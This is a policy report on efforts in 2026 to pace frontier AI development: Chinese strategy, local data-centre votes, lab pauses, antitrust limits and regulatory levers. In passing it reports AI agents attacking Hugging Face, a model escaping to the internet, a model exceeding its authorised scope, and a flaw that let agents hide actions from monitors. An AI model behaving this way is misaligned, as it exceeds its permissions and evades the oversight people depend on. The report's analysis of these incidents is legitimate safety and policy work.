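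Local governments carry out much of this policy by offering companies cheap land, electricity and subsidised computing, since Beijing rewards officials who advance its priorities. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024 with money from the finance ministry and large state banks, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and the state-owned Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of support for AI. Local officials and fund managers therefore have their own reasons to keep building, as the Soviet weapons ministries did even though they had no shareholders.

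American export controls affect Chinese AI developers and chip makers differently. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier export rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Losing access to such chips hurts developers, but it gives Huawei and other Chinese chip makers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Sacks cited this as a reason to sell chips to China. The controls can therefore strengthen Chinese chip makers, one of the groups with the most to gain from continued rivalry.

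China also has advocates of AI safety rules, and American policy affects their success. When Trump's plan came out, a participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for these advocates to argue their case. Abiri sees a milder version of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing, where the government's 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict controls on political content but dropped a proposal to license every service in advance.

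### Superintelligence or wide use?

Most public evidence suggests that Beijing's priority is wide use of AI. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single project. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese developers that say they want AGI, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AI must first learn to act in the physical world.

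Each of these facts has another possible explanation. The American government has not pooled the country's computing power either, yet American companies say they are racing to AGI, so the lack of pooling in China rules out only a large state-run project. Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese developers with so few advanced chips. If the shortage is the main reason, they might behave differently once they had more chips. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba have also said they want to reach AGI.

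Beijing is therefore probably not racing to superintelligence now, as Rendall and colleagues also suspect, but it is less certain that it would stay out if it could compete on equal terms. Even if China wanted only to use AI widely, it would want many chips and data centres. So it might readily accept a ban on superintelligence but resist a limit on total compute.

### The votes against data centres

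On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Other counts put the number of restrictions as high as 44. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 21 restrictions passed in Ohio alone.

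Some of the midterm ballot measures restricting data centres last only 180 days, and many apply only to projects above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the results when it describes them as bans on construction or on all planned facilities. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction and halted every planned project. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

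A limit of 25 megawatts is still strict for AI companies, because it would rule out a site a quarter the size of the one in the Carnegie model. It would allow many ordinary data centres. The measures' main weakness is that they cover only a few dozen of the country's more than 19,000 municipalities, so a company can often build elsewhere. State law also protects many projects that already have approval. A National Law Review article advising developers and investors predicts that existing data centres will command higher rents because they will face less new competition. Local limits could therefore benefit the companies that built first.

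Residents who oppose data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, pollution, water use and having no say over what gets built. In Memphis, Black-led groups campaigned against pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre, and organisers elsewhere describe where such facilities are built as environmental racism. Opposition crosses party lines. A Heatmap survey in August found that 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities, and in an Ohio poll 55% of adults did. Trump has said that communities which reject them will become "backwards and poor".

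The issue may have helped some Democrats. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. A statewide pause in approvals would matter more than any of the local votes, because developers could not avoid it by moving to the next town. But the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual swing against a president's party also hurt Republicans, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

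### Workers and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Unions' positions on AI differ by trade. Construction unions have generally supported data centres, which give their members work, just as building dreadnoughts did for British shipbuilders in 1909. Unions of writers, actors and drivers have sought limits on how employers use AI to replace them. Neither group has made slowing frontier research its main demand.

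In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

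The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior staff at Google. Some had contributed to the fear of losing to China. In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. His testimony is consistent with signing, since he opposed a pause by America alone and the statement proposes an international effort.

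The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and signing did not commit their employers to anything. This is less than many reports of an industry revolt might suggest, and it probably explains how such senior people could agree. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow the race, and John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for slowing down without waiting for the government.

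Employees have more direct power than the statement shows, because companies need them. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that some AI workers can be considered geopolitical actors in their own right. After Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group amid massive objections from OpenAI's staff. The lost donation was nearly half of what the industry's campaign spent on the whole election.

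### Do the opponents want the same thing?

The groups have overlapping enemies but different aims, and AI companies could satisfy most of them without slowing frontier research.

| Group | What it wants | What might satisfy it while the race continued |
|---|---|---|
| Residents near data centres | Lower bills, less pollution, a say over sites | Companies that pay for grid upgrades or build elsewhere |
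| Unions of threatened workers | Protection for jobs and pay | Contracts that limit replacement |
| Public First | Safety rules and transparency | Tests and disclosure without a limit on speed |
| Signatories of the employees' statement | Tools for slowing automated AI research | Tools that governments develop but never use |

These differences could also set the groups against each other. Someone who wants only to slow automated research might welcome data centres that serve hospitals or offices, but a resident living next to a noisy data centre gains nothing if its operator switches the chips from training models to answering customers' questions. Public First's donors also include an AI company that needs far more computing capacity.

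Still, opponents can trade support just as the race's backers do. Politicians could combine protection from higher electricity bills with safety tests for frontier models, and win votes from people who care about only one. Public opinion would help, since two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group that favours regulation, thinks members of Congress now fear angry voters more than they fear the industry's money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the industry's super PACs were already changing their tactics in October.

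So far the opponents have won mainly where no national minority could block them. They have stopped or restricted individual data centres, and states have kept the right to pass their own AI laws. The opponents have gained experienced members in Congress, but Congress has not passed a law that slows frontier development. The employees' request also depends largely on an administration that sees speed as the way to beat China.

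## What have AI firms' own slowdowns achieved?

Congress has not slowed frontier development, so the slowdowns of 2026 came from the companies themselves. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals. An older theory of arms races suggests that slowing down alone may still be worthwhile if it persuades a rival to do the same.

### Osgood's theory and Kennedy's test of it

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in an arms race could start de-escalation without a treaty. It would announce a small step, carry it out on schedule whatever the rival did, and invite the rival to take a step of its own. If the rival reciprocated, the first side would go further. The rival had to be able to verify each step, and no step could weaken the first side's ability to retaliate. Osgood called this GRIT, for graduated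 and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

The step-by-step method suits an assurance game, because each completed step gives the rival a reason to trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would use each step to get ahead.

President Kennedy's initiatives of 1963 are the best-known test. On 10 June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and within days Khrushchev said he had stopped producing strategic bombers. By October the two countries had agreed on a hotline, signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests, and cleared the way for sales of American wheat.

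The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the Soviet Union answered the American steps much as Osgood would have predicted, but that neither side gave up much. The United States had just finished a large series of tests and had plenty of data to analyse, and the Soviet Union was probably about to phase out the bombers anyway. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, so they might have reached a test ban without the speech. Relations improved, but both countries kept testing underground and building weapons. The withdrawals that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 followed a similar pattern and removed far more weapons, but by then the rivalry was ending.

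### The pauses at OpenAI

In 2026 Anthropic made its restraint depend more on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, had required it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That may be true, but if every company sets this condition, none will go first, which is the problem Osgood's method was meant to avoid.

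OpenAI was the first to stop work, but it did so in response to an emergency, not to invite other firms to slow down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and other research and product work went ahead, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. On 3 September the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model whose hacking ability had prompted much of the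 caution.

The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December OpenAI's latest model was GPT-6.2, so it had skipped only one release.

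These pauses produced repairs. During the second one, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environment. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet, and the company fixed these flaws before restarting. It also expanded its monitoring after July, which continues to take roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A company in no hurry would have needed the same repairs, but OpenAI made them before training more capable models.

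The pauses were much weaker as signals to rivals. OpenAI seems to have announced the August pause only once it was over. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those three weeks, a rival that wanted to respond could not easily tell whether training was still paused. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had some access to OpenAI's systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

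Anthropic also paused some of its training over the summer, but it had had incidents of its own, so it was probably not responding to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) tried to turn such decisions into a shared policy. He argued that the models of 2023 had been too weak to teach researchers much about controlling AI, but that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the first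 proposal. That commitment stopped no work, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

OpenAI head Sam Altman, SpaceXAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. This promise was the clearest case in 2026 of a firm matching a rival's step, although the step was a means of verification rather than a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026).

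Both companies have delivered less access than they promised. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praises them for letting evaluators in, but finds that they have given them less access than employees get in order to protect trade secrets. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic was therefore probably moving faster than ever during the months when its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

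Firms also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models on 9 November. Google launched four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Anthropic. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

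The essay also gave China little reason to respond. Amodei wanted to keep restricting chip exports and preserve the American lead, so he was asking Beijing to respond to a plan partly designed to hold it back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that China Daily compared the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX".

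On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia nevertheless signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and use, empower an internal team to verify its safety work, submit to an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, points out that the 308-word text names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties, and that every leading developer already had similar arrangements. Signatories could comply without slowing anything. The accord may be most useful as a common commitment that a later law could make binding.

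### Anthropic's November steps

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). No incident had prompted the delay, and he promised to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.

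Anthropic continued smaller-scale development during the delay. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei said this work would make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic had moved dozens of specialists to security projects in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

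The company also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety research is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer.

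These steps fit Osgood's method better than OpenAI's pauses did. Anthropic announced the waiting period in advance, did not make it conditional on what others did, and asked them to follow. But the steps are hard to verify. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or can confirm when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic has published no record of which projects use a new model during the 14 days. Outside evaluators could in principle inspect such a record, but they would also have to judge which research counts as safety work, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

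OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day, proposing limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence and safeguards that a developer would have to demonstrate before passing each new level of capability. It also decided to publish its models' scores over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which gives rivals some information about its progress. It did not match either the delay or the waiting period. It complained that its September pause had carried "a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing other developers' standards.

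### How much time did the steps gain?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The figure is so small because the model assumes that other research and development continues. Pretraining is one of several ways to improve an AI model, and SemiAnalysis expected it to take a small share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026. Researchers can meanwhile refine existing AI models and test better algorithms, which would make the delayed run more productive. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

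Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since Amodei is talking about Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland about how soon anyone faces dangerous AI. If so, the delay sets Anthropic back considerably but gives everyone else very little extra time. It would be worthwhile only if the security work is valuable in itself or rivals respond.

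The waiting period does more in Lifland's model. If a 14-day wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone two milestones:

| Milestone | Definition | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which fully automates their work | About 2 weeks |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |

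A short wait can matter more than a longer delay. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 20% faster. If researchers have to use the old model for two more weeks, they lose about two days of progress. If the new model would double their speed, they lose a week. The loss recurs with every new model, and it grows as AI does more of the research.

All these estimates are medians of wide distributions, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller. They also assume that AI will soon speed up its own development dramatically, which is disputed. When Lifland estimated the effect of a longer wait, he assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier. If the 14-day estimates also assume that every small improvement is covered, they are probably too high.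 A delay at Anthropic also cannot postpone the world's first dangerous model if Google or OpenAI builds it.

### Incumbents, publicity and sincerity

Critics suspect that companies call for restraint to protect their position. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that suited it (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argued in response to the November essay that only the leading developers can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and then shut others out. He also objected that Amodei did not say who would control the regulators. AI Central sees the White House Accord as a draft of such rules, written by companies that already comply.

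The charge is plausible for audits and paperwork, which cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue. It is less plausible for a speed limit at the frontier, which would constrain the leaders first and let others catch up, particularly since know-how spreads quickly. Amodei's proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so Le Pogam's company would probably be exempt. But a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would still face costs that Anthropic can easily afford.

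Anthropic's private lobbying is stronger evidence against it. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress in October and that would have overridden some state safety rules. Six weeks later, after Anthropic had said it would revise that part of the draft, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have been responding to criticism.

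Tech Trenches also accuses Anthropic of seeking publicity, because its warnings keep appearing near product launches and fundraising, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic released models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have fallen near one or the other. A better argument is that investors read about the training delay in the October prospectus, a month before the essay presented it to everyone else as an example of restraint.

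Albergotti thinks Amodei and his colleagues sincerely believe in the danger. Liron Shapira, a safety campaigner he quotes, agrees that Anthropic's staff are concerned, but considers the company hypocritical because its example makes building AI seem acceptable. Sincerity does not determine whether a measure works, since a selfish company can propose a useful rule. But it matters more for voluntary steps, because outsiders have to trust the company to carry them out.

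Commercial pressure makes that trust harder to justify. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists set limits on the new science of recombining DNA. It argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, even if scientific rivals may. Its example is Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

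### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

If one-sided steps gain so little time, companies could slow down together instead, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition. But they treat some agreements as illegal whatever the justification. These usually include agreements to restrict output, and a joint pause could look like one.

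Felstead explains how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses by itself faces little risk because it has made no agreement. If several companies each hire the same auditor, which tells them to pause when a model fails a test, they have a better defence than if they sign a pact with one another. A formal pact carries the most risk, and the terms that would make it effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement.

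Appealing to safety might not protect companies that agree to slow down from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market, but a company that loses could owe three times the damage it caused. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing legal exemptions offer only partial protection. It advises that a court would view an agreement to fund safety research together, with each company choosing its own pace, very differently from an agreement to slow down.

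Regulators have also punished companies for limiting technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement held back a safeguard, whereas an AI pause would be meant to give safeguards time to catch up. Even so, AI companies that agreed to pause would also be agreeing to limit development. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that some American specialists fear a joint slowdown would be an illegal agreement between competitors.

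Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claim that the executives' public support for pacing amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies slowing down individually. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but did not decide whether any agreement existed. The defendants can point out that they have since kept releasing models, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement to slow down.

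The law leaves some room for Osgood's method, since a company may announce and take a step on its own, but inviting a reply carries some risk. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated public invitations to fix prices as unlawful even when nobody accepted them, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called the developers' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work, while Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least enable them. Felstead thinks new guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department would help, but that the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

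## What can be slowed, capped or scrapped in an AI build-up?

A law could require frontier developers to slow down without exposing them to the antitrust claims they would risk by agreeing to do so privately. But it would have to specify what they must slow, and supporters of pacing disagree about that. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a better one first.

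Governments could limit chip production, electricity for data centres, the compute that companies use for AI research, or the capability of new models. They could also make companies wait before using a new model in research, or push them to move chips from research to serving users. The timings in the table are rough judgements.

| Lever | What it restrains | How fast it acts | How easily it is undone |
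|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Growth in total compute | Over several years, because existing chips keep running | Idle factories could restart, but a dismantled supply chain might take over a decade to rebuild |
| Data-centre power | New sites, or the use of existing ones | About two years for new sites, at once for existing ones | New sites take years, but existing ones need only reconnecting |
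| Compute caps on research | Experiments and training | Within days or weeks | Just as fast, because the chips are still there |
| Capability thresholds | The most capable models | Only when a model reaches the threshold | A regulator could raise or waive the threshold |
| Waiting periods | The use of new models to build better ones | From the next new model | At once, because the model is ready to use |
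| Moving chips to serving users | Research, but not total compute | Within days or weeks | Just as fast |

The measures that take effect fastest are mostly the easiest to undo, because they leave the chips in place. Each side therefore gives up little by trying them, but can also more easily abandon the limits and race ahead. A limit on chip production lasts longer but does little at first.

### Chips and electricity

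A handful of governments could stop the production of AI chips, because few companies can make advanced chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a rough plan by campaigners against superintelligence at If Anyone Builds It, notes that TSMC makes most of them and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes one of the key machines. The machine weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The campaigners expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain. They think factories could keep making chips for phones even if AI chip production stopped.

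Restricting electricity is a cruder way to slow a build-up. One advanced AI chip uses about as much power as the average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much as a small city. Refusing new grid connections would have little effect for about two years, while builders finished the sites already under way. A government could cut power to existing sites immediately, but that would stop hospitals and offices from using AI as well as halt research.

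American law is moving away from restricting construction. On 1 December 2026 Congress passed an act that makes large building projects easier to approve and generally stops judges from cancelling approvals over flawed environmental reviews, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026). IFP, which wants the government to prepare for pacing, also recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America.

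### Why a halt in buying is not a reversal

Suppose a company buys chips over five years in yearly lots of 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 units, and each unit lasts five years. It has 100 units when it stops buying. Over the next three years the three oldest lots wear out, leaving 70 units. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, each remaining unit can then do the work that 27 did when buying stopped (3 × 3 × 3), and the 70 together can do the work of about 1,890.

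| Years after the last purchase | Units left | Work done if efficiency triples each year | Work done if it grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 285 | 143 |
| 2 | 85 | 765 | 191 |
| 3 | 70 | 1,890 | 236 |
| 4 | 40 | 3,240 | 203 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fleet shrinks slowly at first because the company bought most of it recently. If it had bought 20 units every year, only 40 would be left after three years. A fast-growing build-up therefore takes longer to shrink. In practice the drop to zero would also be less abrupt, since an owner who could not buy replacements would try to keep old chips running.

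Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and a method that makes training more efficient may not help with other work. But even a gain of 13% a year would be enough for the 70 remaining units to match the original 100.

The assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate is more doubtful, because research needs compute too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute developers used to create 36 pretraining improvements found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year. If that continued, each such improvement would need eight times as much compute after three years, and 70 units of compute could support fewer than a tenth as many improvements as 100 units had at the start. The yearly gain in efficiency would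 then probably shrink. If efficiency tripled in the first year, doubled in the second and rose by half in the third, the 70 units would do the work of 630 original ones instead of 1,890, which is still a large increase.

A halt in chip purchases would slow the growth of AI capability for several years before it reduced capability itself. A government that wanted a faster reduction would have to remove working chips or restrict their use.

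### Amodei's proposals for a law

The law Amodei outlined in November 2026 would restrict how frontier developers train and use models. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier developer would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

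Two further proposals deal directly with speed. One would turn Anthropic's 14-day waiting period into a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could make much longer. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as filtering data, but he wants to stop well short of recursive self-improvement without human involvement or understanding.

Amodei's other speed limit would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He prefers this to compute caps. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set the levels and that his essay proposes none, so nobody can yet say how much this part of the law would slow developers down.

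Zvi Mowshowitz supports the proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts they could be enforced. A company could write a risk report that met the law's requirements but gave regulators little information. He accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and keeping another for its own use. He has the same doubt about mandatory tests.

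Others object that the plan is too modest. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei, however, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead.

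### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

Amodei left open how to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. They would define "well enough" in advance, for example as having a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Once they had met that condition, they could agree on the next limit.

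A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a score of 0.76 to 47%.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
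|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4, able to make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot specify |

Developers can track this score while they train a model, so they could stop a run as it approached the limit. Tests for dangerous abilities usually come later and can miss abilities nobody thought to test for. But Pachocki admits that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit at 0.70 might be too strict or come too late. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither an initial limit nor a date.

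Comparing companies would be difficult, as Microsoft's head of AI has objected. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its error per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. The company that splits the passage into 125 tokens gets 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 160 gets about 0.63 and appears to have broken a limit of 0.70 that its rival has not reached.

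Regulators could fix this by dividing the error by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still need a common set of test material, because Pachocki's scores come from OpenAI's internal code, which other companies cannot use. But any developer that obtained a shared test set could train on it to improve its score.

A bigger problem is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models more capable. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning has greatly increased capability without lowering perplexity. A developer could therefore stop at a perplexity limit and keep improving its model through post-training, though Pachocki did say that developers should use other measurements too.

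A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that perplexity is a better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company that found a better algorithm could train a stronger model without using more compute, but the gain would show up in the model's perplexity score.

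### Compute caps or evidence of safety?

The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Its main argument is against making progress depend on a safety case, a documented argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under the safety-case approach, a developer would have to stop if outside auditors were not convinced.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares safety-case-based pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Blocking dangerous models also does nothing about other risks. A company that never builds the dangerous model might still discover a better training method and have it stolen.

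Westover also doubts that anyone can yet make a sound safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve models, so developers might carry on as before, but with official approval. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own products.

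A compute cap avoids some of these problems. Regulators could count chips and hours without deciding whether a particular model was safe, and they could start before anyone had built a dangerous one. But they would still have to make that difficult judgement before lifting the cap, to know whether research could safely speed up again. The cap would allow time to develop the better safety cases needed for that decision.

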